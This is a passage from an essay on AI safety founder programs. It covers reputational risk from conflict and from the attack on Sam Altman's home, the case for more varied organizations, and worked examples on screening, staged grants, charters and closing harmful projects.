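Most of the argument took place on forums that people in the field read, so any damage was probably more to trust within the field than to its public reputation. 80,000 Hours thinks that personal conflict can seriously harm a field by making cooperation and recruitment harder. Its example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who showed in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands. After he fell out with his colleagues, they gave up the practice, and thousands of patients died.

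Founder programs are especially vulnerable to this kind of conflict. New founders may depend on the same few people for money, introductions and sometimes a place to live, which makes it risky to complain. A program that is valuable for its contacts can also lose most of that value if people stop trusting it, even if the accusations against it are false.

### Stop AI and the attack on Altman's home

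PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for a halt to the development of the most dangerous AI systems. Its American counterpart, a separate organization, refused to let two activists carry out illegal protests, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. "I kicked them out," its director, Holly Elmore, says in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). In 2024 the two founded Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban. Stop AI grew out of this quarrel rather than a founder program.

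In February 2025 members of Stop AI chained OpenAI's front door shut and sat in front of it. A jury convicted one of them of trespassing and other charges, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026), and a judge sentenced her to two weeks in jail. When Stop AI invited journalists to a press conference before the trial, only Gazetteer SF came, according to its article *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

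Stop AI got far more attention in November 2025, when OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of an apparent threat from a former member of the group. WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices* reported the lockdown the same day. Stop AI then announced that one of its co-founders had assaulted another member during an argument over access to its funds and had renounced nonviolence. It had expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies, though it said it knew of no specific threat. He disappeared, and in 2026 the group told Gazetteer SF that none of its members had seen him since.

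On April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about human extinction from AI. In July he was still awaiting a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His lawyer has said he was in a mental health crisis at the time of the attack.

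Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI counted him as a member. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and described his connection to the group. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether he would be banned for speaking about violence. Stop AI said yes, and he stopped posting.

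Some people blamed the wider field anyway. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want AI regulated or paused.

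Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos also rejected the blame, but said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action. He wanted the field to work continually to prevent radicalization.

Having fewer organizations wouldn't have prevented this, because the suspect didn't belong to any. PauseAI's American organization already has volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and obey the law, and it rejects protest signs that show blood. Such rules can control what volunteers do at a protest, but not what a stranger does after reading a public forum. Strict rules can also drive people to leave and start their own groups, as they did with Stop AI's founders. Similarly, if a founder program rejects a reckless applicant, the applicant may start an organization anyway.

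The attack may not have hurt the field overall. Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam says in Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement* that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible. He thought the movement was gaining visibility and leverage even as people condemned its fringe. Peaceful protest has continued. In October 2026, activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide protest, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

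### Would more varied organizations limit the damage?

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks that safety groups share political risk because they are so alike. Many of them have the same few funders, recruit from the same universities and copy one another's methods. Leicht points out in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that they rarely disagree in public, so when one group's idea turns out badly, the others can't easily distance themselves from it. His example is SB 1047, a California bill to regulate frontier AI that the governor vetoed in 2024. Some groups campaigned for it as hard as they could, and most of the others suffered from the backlash too.

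Leicht compares AI safety with the climate movement, where Extinction Rebellion's protests annoy people and hurt some climate groups, but not those with a clearly different focus. He would like some AI safety groups to be openly Republican, some to work with trade unions, and some to do only research and leave campaigning to others. A scandal or failed campaign would then mainly hurt groups similar to the one responsible.

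If organizations differ from each other, a scandal could hurt fewer of them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each organization has a 2 percent chance of a scandal each year, and that a scandal at one hurts every organization like it. With 20 similar organizations, each has a 33 percent chance of being hurt in a given year. With 40, the chance rises to 55 percent. But if the 40 fall into four distinct groups of ten, and a scandal hurts only its own group, the chance is 18 percent. The field could then have twice as many organizations and twice as many scandals, while each organization was less likely to be hurt.

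This supports encouraging founders only if they start different kinds of organizations. Leicht doesn't think the lack of variety comes from too few organizations, and a founder program that produced more of the same kind would increase the shared risk. He also wants organizations to take bigger political gambles once their failures no longer hurt everyone else, which would probably mean more failures.

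The differences also have to be visible to outsiders. PauseAI and Stop AI had fallen out over civil disobedience well before the attack, and both publicly opposed violence, but critics still discussed them together. Their names are so similar that this disagreement may not be enough to persuade a White House adviser that they are separate.

In July 2026 Leicht found that the movement still "lacks genuine breadth", with only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington ready to use the money that staff at AI companies were about to have. Leicht argued in *The Flood* that concentrated spending gives opponents an obvious target. He pointed to a Democratic primary in New York in which a network of safety-minded political groups backed Alex Bores and the network's industry rival spent heavily against him. Bores lost, and Leicht thought fights like this were scaring politicians away from AI altogether.

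Leicht wants donors to start building alternatives soon, but he doesn't think anyone can do it quickly. A new group in Washington needs trusted senior staff and time to test its message, and people will be suspicious if it spends a lot before it has a track record. A founder program could help by finding people with political experience outside the usual AI safety circles. But if it only helped inexperienced founders set up quickly, it could cause the backlash that Leicht hopes to avoid.

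### Is there evidence of lasting damage?

No published poll seems to have measured trust in AI safety organizations before and after any of these events. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions that most Americans are pessimistic about AI's effects, mainly because of more immediate concerns such as jobs and human relationships. That doesn't show what they think of the people who warn about extinction.

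Funding figures show no lasting decline. Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown steeply since 2024, and money has kept coming from other sources. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by frontier AI companies, gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, including one at Apollo Research, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

However, much of this money comes from people who were already convinced that AI is dangerous, and who would probably keep giving after a scandal. A scandal is most likely to put off donors who had only begun to take an interest. If the FTX scandal or the attack on Altman's home put some of them off, total funding could still have risen, but by less than it otherwise would have. To find out whether this happened, someone would have to ask donors and officials who turned AI safety groups away why they did so.

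## What screening and advice can prevent

If founder programs and funders could keep harmful projects from starting, or stop them early, fewer donors and officials would have reason to turn away from AI safety. How well programs and funders need to judge applicants depends on how many would do harm and how much harm each would do.

### How good a screen must be

Imagine a program with 100 applicants. Ten of them would each do 20 units of harm, and the other 90 would each do 1 unit of good. If the program funded everyone, the result would be 90 − 200 = −110 units, or −1.1 per applicant.

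Now suppose the staff reject 70 percent of the harmful applicants but also mistakenly reject 20 percent of the useful ones. They fund 72 useful projects and three harmful ones, so the result is 72 − 60 = 12 units, or 0.12 per applicant. If they kept rejecting 20 percent of the useful applicants, they would have to reject 64 percent of the harmful ones to break even.

With fewer harmful applicants, the staff can afford to miss more of them:

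| Harmful applicants | Result per applicant if everyone gets funding | Result if staff reject 70% of harmful and 20% of useful applicants | Share of harmful applicants they must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −3.20 | −0.56 | 84% |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.12 | 64% |
| 5% | −0.05 | 0.46 | 24% |
| 2% | 0.58 | 0.66 | none |
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.73 | none |

In the last row, the program would do better to fund everyone. If fewer than about 1.4 percent of founders would do harm, this kind of screening loses more in good work than it saves in prevented harm. Someone who thinks harmful founders are very rare, as Kidd does, can reasonably object to strict screening, and someone who expects one in ten to do harm can reasonably insist on it.

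Catching 64 percent of harmful applicants would be difficult. In the example, 4 percent of funded projects are harmful, so a program that starts ten organizations a year would fund a harmful one about every two and a half years. Its staff would get little practice at recognizing harmful projects and could hardly tell whether their criteria worked.

Harm can also come years after the interview. Irregular's founders started their company in 2023, and its tests went wrong in 2026. Founders often change their plans, for example when customers will pay more for something else, and an interviewer can't assess plans that a founder hasn't made yet.

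### Vetting founders and ideas

Vetting works best against problems that already exist when a founder applies, such as a poor understanding of AI risk or an idea that experts know to be dangerous. Nearly every program and funder does some vetting.

Catalyze planned to choose people who were altruistic, shared its values and were easy to work with. A panel of experts with varied opinions would then judge research proposals by their path to impact, how far they could grow and how promising they seemed. These criteria mostly measure how much good a project could do, so a tool that speeds up all AI research, including work on capabilities, might score well on all of them.

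Catalyze relied on founders' values to prevent this, along with some legal protections. Kidd recommended that it also find an adviser experienced in judging dual-use research, which can serve both safe and dangerous purposes. An adviser seems a better safeguard because founders with excellent values can still misjudge how others will use their work. Applicants can also easily fake good values, and adverse selection will make this problem worse if they learn what to say.

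In its 2024 call for applicants, Catalyze Impact also asked for a "scout mindset", meaning that founders look for new information and change course when they find it. This may protect against harm better than good intentions do, but almost anyone can claim to have it. Catalyze partly addressed this problem by having participants work on joint projects online before it decided which teams could continue to the in-person phase in London. Staff can learn more from watching a founder respond to several weeks of criticism than from reading an application form.

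Joe Collman warned Catalyze about how it would measure promise. Nobody can observe an organization's future impact, so selectors use substitutes such as publications or experts' opinions. Using the most natural substitutes, which everyone else also uses, helps a project get funding but works against neglected ideas. He suggested using several less obvious ones, and pointed out that if one person invents them all, they will all reflect that person's confusions. Screening for harm has the same problem, because interviewers who share one idea of what a dangerous project looks like will miss the same dangerous projects.

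Collman also wanted Catalyze to collect as much data as possible on how its organizations went wrong. One program would have too few cases to learn much from, but six programs of ten organizations each could pool their records. At the rate in the example, they would together have two or three harmful projects to study each year.

Vetting also takes more time than funders have. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he spent far more than the required hours on applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but still couldn't seriously investigate all the promising ones and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. Catalyze Impact told members of its donor circle to expect two to ten hours of work per round of three to six proposals. That is between 20 minutes and a little over three hours per proposal, although members could leave the decision to independent experts.

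### Experienced co-founders and advisers

An experienced co-founder can prevent beginners' mistakes, such as publicizing a sensitive finding or repeating an approach that has already failed. The co-founder can also catch mistakes that arise when the plan changes after the screening interview.

A commenter on the account of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project explained why ordinary startups often manage without an expert. When Dropbox began, nobody was an expert in storing files online, so its founders could become the leading experts by building the product. If they had failed completely, it wouldn't have mattered much. In AI safety, experts already exist, and a founder who learns by trial and error may do damage along the way.

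80,000 Hours generally recommends working in a field for one to three years before leading an independent or high-stakes project, and longer in very technical areas. It makes an exception for emergencies like COVID-19, when people couldn't spend a year training before helping. Anyone who expects transformative AI within three years might well think the exception applies.

Co-founders are an imperfect safeguard because they usually believe in the project as much as the founder does and, in a company, also own part of it. Programs that match people by how well they get on, as Catalyze did, may also keep founders from pairing with the people most likely to object.

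Advisers have less at stake, but founders can ignore them. For larger projects, 80,000 Hours therefore recommends both a board and strong co-founders to check the chief executive's most important decisions. It notes that as leaders become more successful, people become less willing to criticize them, so founders may need to set up these checks deliberately. A board can usually dismiss the chief executive, but founders often choose the first board, and a board of friends will rarely use that power.

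Some programs help govern the organizations they support. According to Granted AI, a directory of grants, Halcyon Futures offers board participation as well as seed funding and introductions to co-founders. This gives it influence long after it has made a grant. But Halcyon also has a venture fund, and a board member whose fund owns shares has a financial reason to favor growth.

Even close advisers may not change a startup's strategy much. Seldon Lab reported that it had less effect on the strategy of the startups in its first batch than on other things, because their founders had strong opinions. Seldon thought those opinions were mostly good, but it might have had just as much trouble changing bad ones.

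### Consulting others and starting small

Consulting others matters most before a founder does something hard to undo, such as publishing a dangerous finding. 80,000 Hours advises founders to ask whether others expect serious harm and, if an approach seems neglected, why more experienced people haven't taken it. They may not have thought of it, or it may have a flaw that newcomers can't see.

In its *Frequently Asked Questions* for Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving strongly recommends that founders first talk to people who may already be working on their problem, and suggests using an early grant to do so. Some founders will find that the work fits better inside an existing organization, and Coefficient Giving is willing to fund a new team there instead.

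Screening and advice mainly prevent duplication. They prevent harm only if the people consulted know about the danger and admit it, and some of those people may be future competitors with their own reasons to discourage a newcomer. They also do little to prevent mistakes in carrying out a project that everyone supports, as with Irregular's tests.

Small trials are better at exposing such mistakes. Before testing a model's hacking ability, a company can run a harmless program that tries to reach the internet from the test environment. If it succeeds, the environment isn't isolated. An advocacy group can show a draft law to a few former officials before it approaches a legislator. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project found that funders were sometimes more willing to back a risky project if its founders tested risky steps in small, temporary ways, understood the dangers unusually well and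 had advisers they trusted.

Founders can't test some steps on a small scale. A founder who publishes a secret can't take it back, and a campaign that goes well in one town may still provoke a backlash when it becomes national.

Growth is also hard to reverse, because shrinking means firing people. 80,000 Hours thinks founders more often overestimate than underestimate the value of growing, because the benefits to their own organization are easier to see than the harms to the field. New staff need managers, who are scarce, and a group that grows quickly tends to make more errors of judgement.

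Coefficient Giving, by contrast, says it wants to "bet big from the start" on organizations it strongly believes in, and recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization that Geoffrey Irving leads. Irving has worked on AI safety for many years, so the funder is relying on his record instead of a small trial. That is reasonable for alignment research, where mistakes can usually be corrected, but it would be much riskier for a new organization that lobbies governments. 80,000 Hours likewise advises matching vetting to the stakes, with little for a few university events and a great deal for a campaign for a major policy change.

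### Short grants or long ones

A short grant lets a funder reconsider a project before it has gone far wrong. This is its main advantage over vetting, which can't detect a later change of plan. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's only funded fellow got money for six months, with the possibility of the same amount again. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, may pay for longer or more expensive projects in installments. Under its *Secure AI Grant*, later payments can depend on progress, and grantees report regularly on agreed milestones.

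Funders who value this control have to weigh it against Collman's objection that six months of funding pushes founders towards safe, familiar work, and that exploration needs about two years.

Funding a project in stages can stop harmful work early, but it can also end good projects. Suppose a funder pays for a two-year project six months at a time, with three reviews. If each review stops 40 percent of the remaining harmful projects, the three together will stop 78 percent of them. But if each review also wrongly ends 10 percent of the remaining good projects, 27 percent of those will lose their funding. The good projects most at risk are the exploratory ones, which have the least to show after six months.

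Reviewers may also miss harm because most milestones measure progress, and a harmful project can make progress too. For example, a startup that drifts into selling RL environments will probably beat its revenue targets. Targets can also mislead by distorting behavior. 80,000 Hours gives the example of British hospitals, which faced a penalty if patients waited more than four hours. Some hospitals asked ambulances to drive more slowly. A founder whose salary depends on a milestone has a similar reason to reach it by any available means. One reader of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's account proposed tying bonuses, as well as funding, to short-term milestones, which would strengthen this incentive.

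Small grants may also deter good people. Two of the project's three offers went unused, and another reader asked whether ten times as much money would have changed the recipients' minds. The team didn't know, but explained that the panel had plenty of money and had offered little because the recipients' plans were open-ended.

Funders can avoid part of the conflict by supporting the person for longer than the project. Collman suggested this for very uncertain work, and Coefficient Giving now does something close to it. Its *Navigators Incubator* pays people for six months to two years to study a problem and develop a plan, and aims to match their current salary up to a generous limit. Their proposal then goes through the normal grant review, with no promise of money. If it leads nowhere, Coefficient Giving will help them find another role. Participants can therefore give up a bad idea without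 immediately losing their income.

Tailwind's grants are also longer than the ones Collman criticized. Its first type of grant lasts 9 to 18 months and the next type lasts 18 to 36. Founders who are doing well can ask for more funding after as little as three months. Longer grants leave more room for exploration, but a founder who goes wrong early may have a year or more before the funder has to decide whether to continue funding them.

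A funder could still review a project often without creating the pressure Collman describes. It could guarantee salaries for two years and meet the founders every three months, but stop the project in that time only if it seemed likely to do harm. The founders wouldn't have to produce quick results, and the funder would still notice a change of plan. But grantmakers, who are already scarce, would have to find time for the meetings.

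### Charters and investors

Founders can also make it harder for themselves or their investors to change an organization's purpose later. Catalyze planned to help founders write a charter that would make such changes legally difficult. It also planned to help them vet investors and board members, or to suggest people with a strong interest in AI safety.

One common structure is the public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors must weigh against shareholders' returns. Seldon says it helped startups in its first batch become public-benefit corporations. It also says it blocked a "predatory" investor who, by its own estimate, might have had a 40 percent chance of destroying a startup's mission within two years. Nobody can check what would have happened. But choosing investors carefully probably matters more than most of a charter's wording,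 because investors influence a company's decisions all the time.

Funders disagree slightly about which legal structures they will accept. Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to fund for-profit projects unless they are public-benefit corporations, and says it is best placed to support nonprofits. BlueDot Impact accepts either form but thinks a nonprofit is often the best fit because, in its view, the incentives to do good rarely line up well with the incentives to grow a business.

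A public-benefit charter usually states the company's purpose in general terms. A company that exists "to help people develop AI safely" could sell RL environments to every frontier AI company and claim to be fulfilling its purpose. Usually only shareholders can go to court to enforce the charter, and they may want the sales. Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, and people still disagree about whether founding it did more harm than good.

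A charter also doesn't bind employees who leave. When Google made its deal for Mechanize's staff, it hired many of the engineers and left the company in place. If Mechanize had been a safety startup with a strict charter, the charter would still have bound the company but not the engineers who went to Google.

More specific terms might work better. For example, an agreement could require a particular director's consent before the company sells training material to a frontier AI company. But this restriction would probably make the company less attractive to investors, and the founders who most need it may be the least willing to accept it.

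### Closing a harmful project

Since some harmful projects will get through, a program also needs to be able to close them, as one commenter on the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project argued. In the first example in this section, three harmful projects got past the staff and did 60 units of harm. If the program had closed each one after half the damage, the overall result would have risen from 12 units to 42. To achieve the same result through vetting, the staff would have had to catch 85 percent of harmful applicants instead of 70 percent, without rejecting any more useful ones.

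Funders still need to vet a project strictly at the start if it could do its damage all at once, for example by publishing a secret, because closing it afterward wouldn't help.

The commenter also expected founders to listen more to people who fund and advise them closely. If so, a program that rejects a founder it has doubts about gives up its chance to restrain them.

I think this argument is weaker than it sounds for founders who need the program. If ten reckless founders apply and only four would go ahead without help, rejecting all ten prevents six harmful projects. Accepting them does as well only if the program persuades at least six to stop before they do any damage, and it would also have given all ten money and credibility. The argument is much stronger for a founder who already has money and will start anyway. An adviser then risks little by staying in touch, as long as the adviser's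 name doesn't help the project raise more.

A project is easier to close if the founder and funder agreed beforehand on when to do so. They might decide that a startup will close or return to its original plan if most of its income comes from making models more capable. An advocacy group might agree to stop a campaign if two of three named advisers expect serious harm. 80,000 Hours observes that people find it very hard to abandon a strategy, so bad choices often continue even after everyone knows they are bad. A written agreement makes it harder for founders to find reasons to carry on.

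But such conditions only cover dangers that someone foresaw, and a funder can usually enforce them only while the organization still needs its money. In its answers to founders, Coefficient Giving explains when they can ask for more funding but not what would make it end a grant early. The Navigators program's help with finding another role may make founders more willing to close than a threat would, since those with somewhere to go have less reason to defend a failing project.

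### What programs and funders publish

The main programs and funders say much more about the founders they want than about the harm they want to avoid:

| Program or funder | Whom or what it looks for | Stated measures that could limit harm |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyze | People who want to prevent severe harm from AI, will change their minds, and have technical or operational skills | Second selection after the online phase; planned help with charters and investors |
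| Halcyon | Leaders from business, policy and academia | Board participation |
| Seldon | Technically strong teams motivated by safety | Work on governance and choice of problem |
| Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind | Ambitious, fast-moving founders who can build teams | Advice to consult others first; for-profits only as public-benefit corporations |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Individuals, independent researchers and new projects | Small grants |

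Catalyze is the most explicit about harm, since it named the risk of speeding up capabilities in its proposal and listed remedies. Its pilot is also the only one of these with figures that give some idea of how selective it was, with eleven organizations coming from more than 200 applicants. These figures don't give an acceptance rate, because some organizations had several founders, and even an acceptance rate wouldn't show how many harmful applicants Catalyze had rejected.

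Seldon planned for five to ten teams in its second batch, but its proposal gave no acceptance rate. The proposal listed the risk that some companies might drift away from safety-critical problems as one of the most likely ways for the program to fail. Seldon expected those companies to build useful tools with less impact, and the proposal didn't discuss companies that might do harm. MATS's description of Halcyon covers the areas Halcyon's staff work in and their backgrounds in investment and grantmaking, but not how they would judge a risky proposal.

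Coefficient Giving publishes the most detailed advice. Its *About Project Tailwind* asks for people who care more about solving big problems than making big profits. The funder automatically filters out proposals that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or that its systems identify as AI-written. Promising founders then submit a full proposal and have a short pitch meeting, though the strongest can go straight to the meeting. Tailwind's public criteria don't include a test of whether a project could make things worse. Coefficient Giving hasn't published an acceptance rate for this first call.

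The funder's grantmakers may well ask about harm in private, and they have a reason not to publish some of their questions, because applicants could prepare answers. But a public rule about which projects it won't fund would be hard to game and might discourage some people from proposing them. Such a rule is more important because the funder says it prefers founders who move quickly. Collman warned that programs find it much easier to select organizations that move efficiently than ones that have chosen a good direction.

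The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, it is in a transitional period and hasn't published a report on its grants in a long time, so outsiders can't easily see what it has been funding. In ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, a related team that has also made grants under the fund compares itself to a venture capital firm that backs many startups and hopes to profit from the few that succeed. One of its examples is a niche policy proposal that governments may ignore but that could have an outsized impact.

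That comparison leaves out the possibility that the proposal does unusually large harm, and 80,000 Hours considers AI policy the riskiest area it recommends. The same team is also a good example of why a field needs funders who will take chances. It was the first to pay for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of communicating with the public.

Small grants can still carry serious risks. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, worth about $6 million, with one full-time employee. It could do this because its individual grantmakers decide independently. Coefficient Giving had about 70 staff working on AI safety and made a similar number of grants, worth about $400 million. Manifund's grants averaged about $26,000, which is too little to justify spending weeks investigating each one. But $26,000 is enough to pay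 for drafting a bad law or publishing a dangerous finding, so funders should consider what a project will do, as well as its cost, when deciding how closely to investigate it.

Founders with venture capital can avoid all of these screens. An investor who only wants a good return has no reason to ask whether a product speeds up AI. The programs try to direct founders to more careful investors. Coefficient Giving will forward promising for-profit proposals to safety-motivated investors, and Catalyze set up a network for investors who care about the field. However, a startup can soon outgrow the people who first screened it. According to Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*, Seldon invests up to $500,000 in each startup in its second batch. The companies in its first batch had already raised more than $10 million in total and won contracts with xAI and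 Anthropic.

A program is partly responsible for founders who get money elsewhere if they wouldn't have thought of founding anything without its publicity. In the first example, the staff rejected seven harmful applicants. If two of them raised venture capital and went ahead, they would do 40 units of harm, turning the program's gain of 12 into a loss of 28. About five of the 18 useful applicants the staff wrongly rejected might also go ahead, which would reduce the loss to 23.
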